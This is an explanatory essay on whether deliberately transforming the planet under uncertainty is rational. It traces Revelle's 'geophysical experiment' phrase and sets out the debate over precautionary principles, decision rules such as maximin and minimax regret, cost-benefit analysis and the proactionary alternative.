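# The "planetary experiment" argument: whether it is rational to transform the planet on purpose under uncertainty

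## What it means to call something a planetary experiment

A planetary experiment is an action that affects the whole Earth, has unknown results, and allows no control group or second trial. Burning fossil fuels is the usual example. The phrase comes from oceanography, and the scientist who coined it was not arguing for caution. Critics have put other actions in the same class, including the release of ozone-destroying chemicals, the first atomic bomb test, plans to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, and the building of advanced artificial intelligence. They argue that people should avoid such actions, or at least slow them down, because there is only one planet and a mistake may be permanent. Their opponents reply that holding back is also a gamble.

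### Revelle and Suess

In 1957 Roger Revelle, director of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, and the chemist Hans Suess published a paper on how carbon dioxide passes between the air and the sea. Few scientists at the time worried about the gas. The main reason, according to the historian Spencer Weart in *The Discovery of the Risk of Global Warming* (1997), was that the oceans hold about fifty times as much carbon dioxide as the atmosphere, so most experts expected them to absorb whatever industry added.

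Suess had found a way to check using carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that cosmic rays constantly make in the air. The carbon-14 in coal and oil decayed long ago, so burning them dilutes the carbon-14 in the atmosphere and in the wood of growing trees. Using carbon-14 measurements, Revelle and Suess estimated that a molecule of carbon dioxide spends about ten years in the air before it dissolves in the sea, and that the oceans turn over completely in several hundred years. They concluded that most of the carbon dioxide from fuel must already be in the sea.

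One paragraph pointed to the opposite conclusion. Dissolved carbon dioxide sets off reactions in seawater that resist any change in acidity and drive some of the gas back out. Revelle calculated that the pressure of carbon dioxide therefore rises about ten times as fast, in proportion, as the total amount in the water. If the air's carbon dioxide goes up by 10 percent, surface water reaches balance after taking up only about 1 percent more. Weart reports in the American Institute of Physics' *Roger Revelle's Discovery* (2021) that Revelle taped this paragraph onto an existing draft, and most of the text around it still reflects the older belief. Revelle also forecast only a mild rise, of 40 percent at most, levelling off after a few centuries. He had assumed that emissions would stay at their 1950s level, though he added that the build-up might matter within decades if fuel use kept growing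 exponentially.

In the same paper Revelle wrote that human beings were "carrying out a large scale geophysical experiment" that could not have been run in the past or repeated in the future. Weart thinks Revelle was pointing to a chance to study the Earth, not giving a warning, and that the word "experiment" sounded benign and progressive to most scientists. Revelle also wanted funding for this research. The International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme, was about to begin, and another historian, whom Weart quotes, called the paper "basically a grant proposal".

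Revelle's other statements mostly support this reading. TIME's *Science* (1956) reported that Revelle "has not reached the stage of warning" but meant to keep watching and recording. Ten years later he wrote that people's attitude to rising carbon dioxide "should probably contain more curiosity than apprehension". But the 1956 article also reports his suggestion that burning fuel might have a violent effect on the climate in fifty years or so, and he had begun to raise the possibility of harm in public. He thought harm was possible, but the famous sentence is about the research opportunity, which he thought was certain.

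### How an observation became a warning

The tone changed around 1960, and Weart traces much of this to events outside climate science. Fallout from bomb tests had spread worldwide, people had begun to worry about DDT and other new chemicals, and they were coming to see factory smoke as a sign of poison rather than prosperity. It had become easy to imagine human industry harming the whole planet. Then Charles Keeling, a geochemist whom Revelle had hired, showed with only two years of measurements that carbon dioxide in the air was rising.

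In 1965 the sentence returned in a new form in *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*, a report to the US president. The appendix on carbon dioxide says: "Man is unwittingly conducting a vast geophysical experiment." Revelle chaired the group responsible for it, according to Physics Today's *Climate Science, 50 Years Later* (2015). The appendix warned that the resulting changes in climate could be "deleterious from the point of view of human beings". It called for better measurements and asked the government to explore offsetting these changes with a deliberate one, for instance by scattering floating reflective particles over the oceans. It estimated that changing the Earth's reflectivity by 1 percent would cost about 500 million dollars a year. Its conclusions did not propose burning less fuel.

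By 1988 people were using the phrase as a warning. That June, more than 300 scientists and policy makers from 46 countries met in Toronto. Their statement, which the Canadian government circulated as the United Nations' *The Changing Atmosphere* (1988), opens with the claim that humanity is conducting an "unintended, uncontrolled, globally pervasive experiment" whose consequences could be second only to those of a global nuclear war. They called for cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 20 percent by 2005. In September the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, spoke of "a massive experiment with the system of this planet itself" in *Speech to the Royal Society (climate change)*. Journalists at TIME wrote of "a dangerous experiment on an unprecedented scale". The Toronto delegates stressed that nobody was in charge of the experiment, whereas Revelle had imagined scientists watching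 it and learning from it.

### Where the word fits and where it misleads

In a laboratory, an experimenter changes one thing, keeps the rest constant, compares the result with a control and repeats the test. Hardly any of this is possible with the planet. Thatcher said in the same speech that there is no laboratory for controlled experiments on the Earth's atmosphere, so scientists have to rely on observing natural systems. Without a second Earth that had burned no coal for comparison, it was hard to explain the disastrous American summer of that year, 1988. TIME noted that the disasters might have come from greenhouse warming or from ordinary variation in the weather.

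In *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, the philosopher Peter Kroes (2015) argues that introducing any new technology into society is not an experiment in the sense natural and social scientists use, because of the problem of control. The purpose is also different. Scientists run experiments to find something out, whereas people burned coal to heat houses and drive engines, and any knowledge of the climate was a by-product.

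The comparison with an experiment partly holds, because people learn the results only by acting, and the action has subjects, who bear the consequences whether or not anyone asked them. Ibo van de Poel (2015) builds on these similarities in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*. He calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of using it to judge its benefits and risks. A bridge of a known design is not experimental in this sense. After fifty years of operation, nuclear power is no longer experimental in some respects, but it still is where waste must stay safe for up to 10,000 years. Van de Poel argues that since society will be experimenting anyway, it should do so on purpose and under rules.

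In 1983, the engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger proposed applying medicine's rule of informed consent to technology. Van de Poel finds this unworkable for three reasons. It is hard to identify everyone a technology may affect. If all of them had to agree, any one person could veto a great benefit to the others. And when the risks are unknown, the information people would need to consent does not exist. These problems are worst on a planetary scale, where the subjects include everyone alive and many people not yet born.

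He therefore goes back to the four principles behind medical ethics and derives sixteen conditions from them.

| Principle | Conditions for a responsible experiment |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 1. Use other reasonable means of learning about risks and benefits first. 2. Monitor data and risks, with respect for privacy. 3. Be able and willing to adapt or stop. 4. Contain risks as far as reasonably possible. 5. Scale up consciously, to avoid large-scale harm and to learn more. 6. Keep the set-up flexible and avoid lock-in. 7. Do not undermine resilience. |
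| Doing good | 8. Have reasonable grounds to expect social benefits. 9. Divide responsibilities clearly. |
| Respecting autonomy | 10. Inform the subjects. 11. Get approval from democratically legitimate bodies. 12. Give subjects influence over how the experiment starts, runs and stops. 13. Let subjects withdraw. |
| Justice | 14. Leave vulnerable people out, protect them further or make sure they profit. 15. Share hazards and benefits fairly. 16. Make harm reversible or, failing that, compensate for it. |

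A planetary experiment cannot meet condition 13, because nobody can leave the planet. Compensation is doubtful too, because it requires someone who escaped the damage and can afford to pay for it. Other conditions depend on how people organise the experiment. A government could monitor a global intervention, divide the responsibilities and seek democratic approval, none of which happened with coal. Van de Poel treats each condition as an obligation that holds unless a stronger moral reason overrides it. Failing one condition therefore does not by itself rule out an experiment, but it does mean that the case for going ahead has to be stronger elsewhere.

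Martin Peterson, another philosopher, doubts that the label is useful. In *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?* (2017) he criticises three possible motives for adopting it. He had earlier objected that the label merely replaces the old question of whether a technology is ethically acceptable, and van de Poel answered that objection in *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments* (2013). The objection succeeds against anyone who uses "experiment" as a verdict. Hospitals run experiments on people every day, and most of us approve because somebody has checked the conditions. Calling something a planetary experiment is therefore at most a reason to start checking the conditions under which it would be done.

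### Purpose, reversal and small trials

People who argue about planetary experiments often fail to distinguish whether a change is deliberate, whether it is reversible, and whether people can test it on a small scale first. An action can have any one of these features without the others.

Purpose matters less to the physical danger than many people assume. Coal plants release sulphur that forms particles in the lower atmosphere, which reflect sunlight and offset some warming. RealClimate (2007) called this "an uncontrolled experiment on aerosol-based geoengineering" that was already under way. Anyone who released such particles to cool the Earth would be doing on purpose what power stations do by accident, and the same particle in the same place reflects the same sunlight either way. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Climate Modification Schemes*, some American scientists drew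 a bolder conclusion at the end of the Second World War. They reasoned that if people were already changing their local weather by felling forests and polluting the air, they might as well change it on purpose.

Purpose affects responsibility, because someone who acts deliberately can choose the dose, watch the results and ask permission first. Some acts fall between plan and accident. A person who knows about a side effect and carries on isn't aiming at it, but can hardly plead ignorance. The 1965 panel wrote that humanity was "unwittingly" changing the air, but anyone who had read its report could no longer do so unwittingly.

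Reversing a change is harder than stopping its cause. The Toronto delegates pointed out that decades can pass between the release of a gas and its full effect, and that past emissions had already committed the Earth to significant warming. Society can also lose the ability to reverse a change while reversal is still physically possible. David Collingridge described this in 1980 as the control dilemma, which van de Poel takes as his starting point. While a technology is young, people can still change it easily but do not know what effects it will have. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that it is hard to change.

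A small trial can avoid the dilemma if people can learn from it about the large version. For this reason, Karl Popper recommended "piecemeal" social engineering, which means changing a limited part of society, looking for errors and correcting them. In a project description at 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, Van de Poel criticizes both supporters and opponents of new technologies for assuming that society decides about them once and for all. The criticism is fair when an action can be taken at different scales. It is weaker when the dangerous effect appears only at full scale, or when what is being tested multiplies by itself, so that even a small release may be irreversible.

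An intervention that grows slowly is also different from one that is tested in stages. In staged testing, people increase the scale gradually and judge the evidence against criteria set in advance before each increase. According to TIME's 1956 article, carbon dioxide emissions from furnaces and engines rose from 3 billion tons a year in 1900 to 9 billion in 1950. There was plenty of time for staged testing over those fifty years, but nobody had set any criteria.

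### Deciding without knowing the odds

Decision theorists distinguish three states of knowledge (*Precautionary Principles*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Under risk, the chooser knows the possible outcomes and can give each a probability. Under uncertainty, the chooser knows the possible outcomes but has only partial or vague probabilities for them, or none. Under ignorance, the chooser does not know all the possible outcomes.

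Under risk, options can be ranked by expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The best option has the highest expected value. Two other rules need no probabilities. Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how far an option falls short of the best choice for the way the world turns out.

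An example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson shows how far these rules can diverge. A lake seems to be dying and nobody fully understands why. The authorities can add iron acetate or do nothing. One group of scientists thinks that the iron will save the lake, another that the lake will recover anyway, and a third that it will die anyway. Everyone agrees that the iron will do some harm to land animals that drink the water. Hansson assigns a value of −12 to the death of the lake and −5 to the harm to the animals.

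| | Iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

Under maximin the authorities leave the lake alone, since −12 is better than −17. Under minimax regret they add the iron, since a regret of 5 is smaller than a regret of 7. Adding iron has the higher expected value only if the first group of scientists has more than a 5 in 12 chance (about 42 percent) of being right, and nobody knows that probability.

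Theorists disagree about which choice is the cautious one. Hansson says that precaution means avoiding the worst case, and so defends maximin. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits people forgo by not acting. Both rules are hard to apply under ignorance, because they require a list of possible outcomes and some of those outcomes are unknown.

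### The weak and the strong precautionary principle

Governments and campaigners have tried to fill this gap with the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse ignoring a threat of serious harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two texts that writers often cite as models, one much stronger than the other.

Governments agreed on the weaker text at the United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to put off "cost-effective measures" against environmental harm. A government can still decide that a measure costs too much or that the threat is not serious enough, and states have to apply the principle only "according to their capabilities".

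About 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists wrote the stronger text, the Wingspread Statement, in 1998. It applies to any activity that "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment, even if the harm would not be serious or irreversible. In such cases precautionary measures "should be taken", and the proponent of the activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of ...". The decision must be open and democratic, and decision-makers must examine every alternative, including doing nothing.

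The weak and strong versions of the precautionary principle differ mainly in who bears the burden of proof, meaning the duty to produce the evidence. Under the Rio Declaration, which states a weak version, a government may act to prevent a harm before the evidence is complete, but someone who wants to build or release something need not prove anything first. The strong version requires an activity to stop or wait until its proponent has shown that it is safe. Critics object that this rule forbids every choice, including inaction. The rule also raises a problem specific to planetary experiments. The proponent of a new drug can meet the burden with trials on a few thousand volunteers, but if small-scale tests of an action would not be informative, the only way to get evidence that it is safe at full scale is to carry it out.

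## The precautionary principle and the objection that it forbids every choice

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all", not that it leads to bad decisions. He reasons that it rules out risky options, and every option carries some risk.

### Risks on every side

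Under the strong version, a risky activity must wait for proof of safety, but a ban may also cause harm. If a government closes its nuclear power stations, people may burn more coal and breathe dirtier air. If it keeps a new drug off the market while researchers run more trials, some patients may die of the disease. Partial regulation and doing nothing may also harm people, and nobody can show in advance that any of these courses is safe. Anyone who applies the strong version to all of them, not only to the new activity, must reject them all. As Sunstein put it in *Precautions & nature* (2008), the principle "bans what it simultaneously mandates".

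Hansson's example of a dying lake shows how a precautionary rule can forbid every choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Martin Peterson's 2003 rule, which excludes any option with some chance, however small, of an outcome below a fixed level. The lake may die whether or not the authorities add iron acetate, and its death counts as −12. If they set the level at −10, the rule excludes both options. If they set it at −15, the rule excludes only adding the iron acetate, which could also harm land animals and bring the total to −17. The rule can guide the choice only if someone has set the level low enough for at least one option to pass.

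Sunstein accepts the weak version but thinks it is almost trivial, since no reasonable person demands certainty before taking precautions. Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, uses the term "dilemma objection" in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* for the combined charge that the principle is either trivial or incoherent. The charge of triviality is easier to answer. Authorities disregarded the dangers of asbestos because they lacked proof that it caused lung disease, so a rule against that excuse would have changed decisions. Steel adds that the weak version limits how people may decide, because it excludes any method that cannot proceed when the evidence is incomplete. This rules out some versions of cost-benefit analysis, which need numerical probabilities.

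The economist Alan Randall has pointed out that the charge of incoherence depends on two assumptions: that any risk triggers the principle, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are about equal. The first is true of the Wingspread Statement but not of the many official texts that apply only to serious or irreversible damage. Steel tested the second by reviewing historical cases that critics had presented as excessive precaution. He found that governments had often not regulated at all. Where they had, the measures were mostly narrow and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on American products containing the sweetener saccharin. Delay, by contrast, had repeatedly led to serious and lasting harm.

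This is good evidence that regulators have erred more often towards delay. It does not apply to every planetary experiment, because a warning label costs very little. A worldwide ban on something that billions of people use would be expensive and could do great harm, so supporters of such bans have to answer Sunstein's objection case by case.

### Why the strong version seems to give advice

Many people find the strong version useful, even if it forbids everything. Sunstein thinks this is because they apply it to only some of the risks, and he gives five psychological explanations for their selectivity.

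Loss aversion means that people dislike a loss much more than they like a gain of the same size, so they give more weight to the side effects of a new product than to the benefits they would miss without it. Many people also believe that nature is benign and that danger comes mainly from human interference. In arguments about planetary experiments, this belief makes leaving the planet alone look free of risk.

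People also judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Sunstein's example is that the public worries a good deal about air travel but gives little attention to heat waves. In probability neglect, people focus on how bad an outcome would be and overlook how likely it is. They may then demand strict controls on a remote risk even if the controls create new risks that are at least as probable. His last explanation is "system neglect", the failure to consider a regulation's effects beyond the problem it was meant to solve. He suggests that experts sometimes disagree with the public because the experts consider the benefits of a practice as well as its harms.

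These explanations are plausible, but they cannot show that any particular fear is mistaken, because a person who notices a danger through a vivid news report may still be right about it. Other biases lead to too little caution. Randall argues that decision-makers tend to ignore small probabilities of catastrophe and to weigh present costs too heavily against future benefits. Steel describes a political bias towards delay when an influential group stands to gain soon and the harm is uncertain or far away. Sunstein's remedy, a "wide viewscreen" that takes in the risks of every option, would also help against these errors.

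### Catastrophes that are merely possible

The philosopher Neil Manson showed in 2002 that restricting the strong version to catastrophes, so that minor risks no longer trigger it, isn't enough to save it. As Turner and Hartzell explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (2004), Manson found three parts in every version of the principle: a damage condition, which specifies the harm; a knowledge condition, which specifies how much people must know about the link between the activity and the harm; and a remedy, which specifies what they should do. His "catastrophe principle" has the weakest possible knowledge condition, so people must take precautions if, for all anyone knows, the activity could lead to catastrophe.

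Manson's objection follows a well-known reply to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal punishment. Critics answered that there might equally be a god who rewards people for following the evidence and punishes those who believe out of fear. If the bare possibility of punishment is a reason to believe, it is also a reason not to. Precautions face the same problem, because stopping a line of research might, for all anyone knows, deprive people of the one tool that would have ended a future plague.

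The natural reply is that precaution requires more than a bare possibility of harm. Hopster, a philosopher who works on climate uncertainty, notes that scholars on all sides apply precaution only to realistic possibilities. David Resnik's version of the principle, also described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires scientific reasons to think a threat is plausible, such as a precedent, an analogy or a coherent explanation of how the harm would happen. A threat can pass this test even if nobody can estimate its probability.

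Deciding how much evidence is enough is harder. Turner and Hartzell point out that if the standard is too high, the principle no longer applies to the uncertain cases it was meant to cover. Hansson, in *The Limits of Precaution* (1997), also found it difficult to draw the line in a principled way, but he insisted that precaution must be symmetrical. Anyone who accepts a speculative story about what a technology might do must also accept equally speculative stories about what might happen without it.

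### What the dying lake teaches

The three decision rules from the previous section disagree about the lake because each uses different information. Let *s* be the probability that iron saves the lake, *r* the probability that it recovers anyway, and *d* the probability that it dies anyway, so that *s* + *r* + *d* = 1. The expected values are:

- add iron: −5*s* − 5*r* − 17*d* = −5 − 12*d*
- do nothing: −12*s* − 12*d*

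The difference between the two is 12*s* − 5, so adding iron is better when *s* is greater than 5/12. The probability that the lake dies anyway drops out, because in that case the authorities lose the lake whatever they do. They are deciding whether to accept a sure loss of 5 for a chance *s* of avoiding a loss of 12.

Maximin's answer depends only on the case that drops out, in which the iron turns out to be useless. It compares −17 with −12, and the difference is the harm to animals. The possibility that the iron saves the lake does not affect the result. Minimax regret takes that possibility into account, and in this example it is equivalent to assuming that *s* is one half. It recommends iron as long as the harm to animals is less than half as bad as the death of the lake.

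| Rule | Add iron | Do nothing | Choice | What the rule needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | worst outcome −17 | worst outcome −12 | do nothing | outcomes ranked from best to worst |
| Minimax regret | largest regret 5 | largest regret 7 | add iron | numerical values |
| Expected value | −5 − 12*d* | −12*s* − 12*d* | add iron if *s* > 5/12 | numerical values and at least an estimate of *s* |

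Even Hansson, who defends maximin, warns that "local cautiousness may add up to global incautiousness", and his own example can show why. Suppose the authorities look after a hundred such lakes and iron would save fifty of them. If they apply maximin to each lake separately, they lose those fifty lakes, a loss of 600. Treating all hundred would have meant a loss of 500 from harm to animals. The lakes that die anyway add the same amount to both totals.

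A planetary experiment allows no such averaging, because there is only one Earth. That makes it more reasonable to care about the worst case, but maximin still has the other defect, that it can let a decision depend on the one scenario in which the choice hardly matters.

### When the worst case should decide

Maximin can give bad advice even in very simple cases. If one option pays 7 or 6 and another pays 15 or 5, it picks the first, however likely the 15 is. Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher, therefore proposed in 2006 that it should apply only under four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls's theory of justice:

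1. Nobody knows how likely the outcomes are, or the estimates are very unreliable.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

His everyday example is buying insurance. A householder pays a premium she will hardly miss to avoid a loss that would ruin her. The lake case does not qualify, because the minimum that maximin guarantees there is a dead lake, and people care a great deal about doing better than that. Gardiner's restrictions therefore rule out the advice that looked odd.

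The usual objection is that few real decisions qualify. Nobody needs a special principle to choose a precaution that costs little and reliably prevents a catastrophe. Steel, who shares this criticism, adds that many decision rules agree in such easy cases, so the cases cannot show which rule to follow when a precaution is expensive. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) is more sceptical. It disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle captures our intuitions about the standard cases, and argues that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation capture them better.

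Gardiner can reply that, with his conditions, people at least know what to argue about. He says the real dispute over climate change is whether the conditions hold, for instance which outcomes are unacceptable. This is useful, but it also means that maximin will seldom settle a planetary question. If a technology is expected to cure diseases or lift people out of poverty, hardly anyone will agree that the gains above the guaranteed minimum matter little.

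A less absolute approach is to give bad outcomes extra weight without basing the choice only on the worst one. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), the philosopher Lara Buchak defends a kind of risk-avoidance that gives more weight to worse scenarios even when their probabilities are known precisely. A person who reasons this way can still accept a small chance of a bad outcome for a large enough benefit.

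### Testing the precaution by its own standard

Steel thinks that most replies to Sunstein fail. Some defenders propose a minimum level of evidence, below which a threat doesn't count. But the evidence that the precaution itself causes harm may also meet that minimum, and then the principle again recommends both for and against the precaution. Per Sandin, another philosopher, suggested that a precaution is always relative to one danger. On this view, a doctor who gives antibiotics before surgery is taking a precaution against infection, and the spread of resistant bacteria is a separate danger. Steel answers that there is no good reason to leave a serious and plausible harm out of the decision, a habit Sunstein had already criticized.

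Others say that the duty not to cause harm is stronger than the duty to prevent it. This doesn't help the principle either, because passing a regulation is an action, so any harm it causes would count for more than an equal harm it prevents.

Steel's own answer is that a precaution should be proportional to the plausibility and severity of the threat, which he makes more exact with two requirements. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* means that among the precautions that pass this test, people should prefer the less costly. To find a suitable version, they choose a safety target and then look for the lowest standard of evidence at which the principle can recommend something without contradicting itself.

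The lake is again a useful example, though Steel does not use it. Suppose the authorities adopt the rule "avoid any course that some scientists think will harm wildlife". The rule forbids doing nothing, since one group of scientists thinks that the lake will die for lack of iron. It also forbids adding iron, since some scientists think that this will harm land animals. That version is inconsistent, and Steel would discard it. Now suppose the rule is "avoid any course that some scientists think will cause the lake to die". No group thinks that iron would kill the lake, so the rule forbids only inaction and recommends adding the iron, which is the opposite of what maximin recommends.

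Steel's test therefore answers the charge that the principle must contradict itself, and it can rule out some uses of the principle. He notes, for example, that if no version can consistently recommend a pre-emptive war, nobody can use the principle to justify one. But much depends on the safety target, which the test does not supply. People who disagree about whether the lake or the land animals matter more will choose different targets, and each may have a consistent rule. When both action and inaction threaten the thing everyone wants to protect, there may be no consistent version at the available level of evidence.

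### Peterson's proof

Peterson once defended the precautionary principle. *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, which he co-wrote, argued that it is no vaguer than other decision principles and can become precise through use. But in 2006 he published a proof that, as a rule for choosing between actions, it conflicts with ordinary requirements of rational choice.

Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the stronger of Peterson's two theorems. It has four premises:

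- **Precaution:** if two acts could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, and one is sufficiently more likely to do so, people should prefer the other. Negligible risks do not count.
- **Trade-offs:** if an act becomes more likely to produce a very good result instead of a merely good one, some increase in the risk of a fatal outcome would exactly cancel the improvement.
- **Dominance:** people should not prefer an act to another that does at least as well whatever happens.
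- **Ordering:** people can rank all the acts consistently.

A "fatal" outcome here is any outcome worse than some limit. Peterson proved that the four premises are inconsistent. Since he found the last three reasonable, he rejected the first.

Boyer-Kassem accepts the logic of Peterson's argument but disputes its premises. Peterson's framework requires a list of possible outcomes, yet many people think the principle matters most when the list is incomplete. For instance, nobody had listed a fatal human disease as a possible outcome of a brain disease in cattle before scientists linked the two. Boyer-Kassem adds that the premise about trade-offs assumes what defenders of precaution deny. The resulting contradiction is unsurprising, because they hold that some outcomes are so bad that no ordinary benefit can make up for a greater chance of them.

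Boyer-Kassem also finds a mistake in how Peterson describes precaution. In an example with the same structure as his but invented numbers, a nuclear plant is leaking and there are two repair plans. The first could kill the repair team in only one way, with a probability of 10 percent. The second could kill them in eight separate ways, each with a probability of about 4 percent, or 32 percent in all. Peterson's rule ranks the plans only by the most likely fatal case of each, so it favors the second plan, even though that plan is about three times as likely to kill the team.

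Peterson replied in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017), and Boyer-Kassem answered in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017). In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2024), Rush Stewart, a philosopher at the University of Rochester, proved more general versions of both theorems, which do not require every pair of outcomes or probabilities to be comparable. He also counts the total probability of the catastrophe, so the example of the leaking plant no longer works.

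Stewart's first theorem concerns a rule that treats all catastrophes alike. Suppose one plan has a 2 percent chance of killing 10,000 people and a 1 percent chance of killing 1,000, while another has a 1 percent chance of killing 10,000 and a 2 percent chance of killing 1,000. Both have a 3 percent chance of catastrophe, so the rule allows either, though by common sense the second is better. This is a sound objection to ignoring the size of catastrophes, but as Stewart acknowledges, a defender of precaution can easily give up that part of the rule.

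The second theorem has only two premises: people should never choose the act with the sufficiently greater chance of catastrophe, and there is at least one case in which they may. These contradict each other, and the theorem is useful because it shows how little a critic has to assume. Anyone who keeps the strict rule must refuse a sufficiently greater chance of catastrophe even for an enormous benefit. Stefánsson reaches a similar result in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2018), proving that two plausible versions of the principle are hard to reconcile with any trade-offs between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

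The theorems show that a strict ban on greater catastrophic risk has drawbacks, but not that caution is irrational. Some philosophers are willing to accept these drawbacks. Paul Bartha and his co-authors propose that people first avoid catastrophe and only then maximise expected value. Stewart prefers to consider the trade-offs first and then use precaution to choose among the remaining options.

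### Learning by trial and error

Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, objected to precaution for a more practical reason, which was that he thought it would make people less safe. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas. A few days later Wildavsky wrote *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to the journal *American Scientist*. He denied in it that the accident had refuted his view that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All".

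He argued that people learn by making mistakes and correcting them. The first models of a machine are rarely reliable, and they improve with experience. If nobody may try anything without a guarantee against error, people will have fewer mistakes to learn from and more faults will remain. The steam engine would never have met that requirement. Proving that no harm will occur is also very expensive, because one hypothetical danger after another has to be ruled out, and that money can't then be spent on dangers that nobody foresaw.

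Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, preventing harm before it occurs, from resilience, the ability to recover afterwards. He wanted more resilience but not complete reliance on it, because that would overload people's capacity to respond. He proposed guarding against only the most likely or most dangerous evils and dealing with the rest as they came. For energy, this meant using many different sources, so that no single failure would be disastrous. He said he would want to limit nuclear power if it seemed likely to dominate the industry.

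The argument works well for steam engines. When a boiler explodes, the survivors can see what went wrong and build a better one. Trial and error therefore needs an error that people can survive, a result that appears soon enough for them to connect it with its cause, and another trial in which to use the lesson. A planetary experiment by definition offers no second trial. The result may also come decades late, as with carbon dioxide, and in the worst case nobody would be left to learn anything. (The argument from ruin, which the section on genetically modified crops takes up, builds on that last possibility.)

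Wildavsky largely granted this. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that if the slightest error could bring down a whole system, people would have to anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover". He later agreed, in *Searching for Safety*, that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, though he still thought resilience was usually better. His preference for variety also counts against many planetary experiments, because they expose everyone to the same mistake at once. It counts against some worldwide bans for the same reason. If every country wrongly gives up a technology, no country will have the experience to show that the decision was a mistake.

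Other critics of precaution make a similar exception. Technology Liberation Front's *The Precautionary Principle* (2022) accepts a light version of the principle for threats that are "tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". The word "immediate" excludes slow changes, which can be just as permanent as sudden ones, and it may be too late to prevent them by the time they become immediate.

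### The proactionary principle

The philosopher Max More wanted to replace the precautionary principle. The alternative came out of a 2004 meeting of the Extropy Institute, an organisation he chaired that promoted technological progress. According to *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), the freedom to innovate is so valuable that those who want to restrict a technology should bear the burden of proof. People should count the benefits they would lose through a restriction as carefully as the harm it would prevent, and they should treat natural and technological risks alike. The statement adds that if the world had applied the precautionary principle widely in the past, there would have been no chlorinated water, electricity supply or X-rays.

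The demand to count lost benefits is fair, and it addresses the same neglect that Sunstein criticized. The historical argument is weaker, because it lists technologies that turned out well and leaves out asbestos. Some of the detailed rules also suit planetary experiments poorly. One rule is to consider restrictions only if the possible impact has "both significant probability and severity", which would exclude a small or unknown chance of an enormous loss. More (2005), in a near-final draft of *The Proactionary Principle*, gives priority to known threats over hypothetical ones and to immediate threats over distant ones, but also to irreversible effects over temporary ones. These priorities conflict in the case of carbon dioxide, whose warming effect in 1957 was hypothetical, distant and possibly irreversible.

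The main difficulty is the burden of proof. When nobody has decisive evidence, whoever bears the burden loses. The Wingspread Statement places it on the person who wants to act, while More's principle places it on the person who wants to restrain them. Either way, the rule settles the dispute before anyone compares the stakes.

Who bears the burden of proof also affects how much people find out. Alessandra Arcuri, a legal scholar, points out that companies that must show their products are safe have a reason to study them, but if products are presumed safe until proven otherwise, companies may prefer not to know. She suggests sharing the burden. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this idea, opponents would have to offer some evidence that serious or irreversible harm is possible, and proponents would have to supply information about the activity. This seems better than either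 extreme because each side would have to produce only the evidence it can reasonably get, and neither would have to prove a negative.

Defenders of precaution could easily adopt one rule from More's principle, that every decision to restrict a technology should come with a trigger for reviewing it later, when conditions may have changed. In *Knowing and acting*, Holbrook and Briggle (2013) compare the two principles as guides for policy and describe the disagreement behind them. Some people would act and fix problems along the way, while others would resolve the problems before acting. A fixed review date lets people do some of both.

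### Comparing the threats

The main rival to the precautionary principle is cost-benefit analysis. Analysts list the possible results of each policy and estimate their probabilities. They price each result by what people would pay to get it or would accept as compensation for putting up with it, then recommend the policy with the highest expected net benefit. They count the harms of acting and of not acting in the same sum, so the method cannot forbid every option.

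Sunstein holds that evidence-based regulation is impossible without assessing both costs and benefits, quantified as far as possible. Keating (2018) quotes and disputes this claim in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?* One objection is that a single total does not show who gains, who loses, or whether the losers agreed to the risk. Another is that insurers can price car accidents and house fires because they have records of many of them, but no such records exist for an event that can happen only once. Hansson uses the term "tuxedo fallacy" for treating decisions about such events as if they were made in a casino, where the gambler knows the odds.

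Hopster defends precaution as a rule for situations in which cost-benefit analysis does not give an answer, and a modest version of the principle can serve as that rule. Under this version, people still compare the credible threats from acting with the credible threats from holding back. They judge both by the same standard of evidence and do not ignore either because proof is missing. If one side's threats are clearly worse, they take the least burdensome precaution that deals with them without creating a comparable threat.

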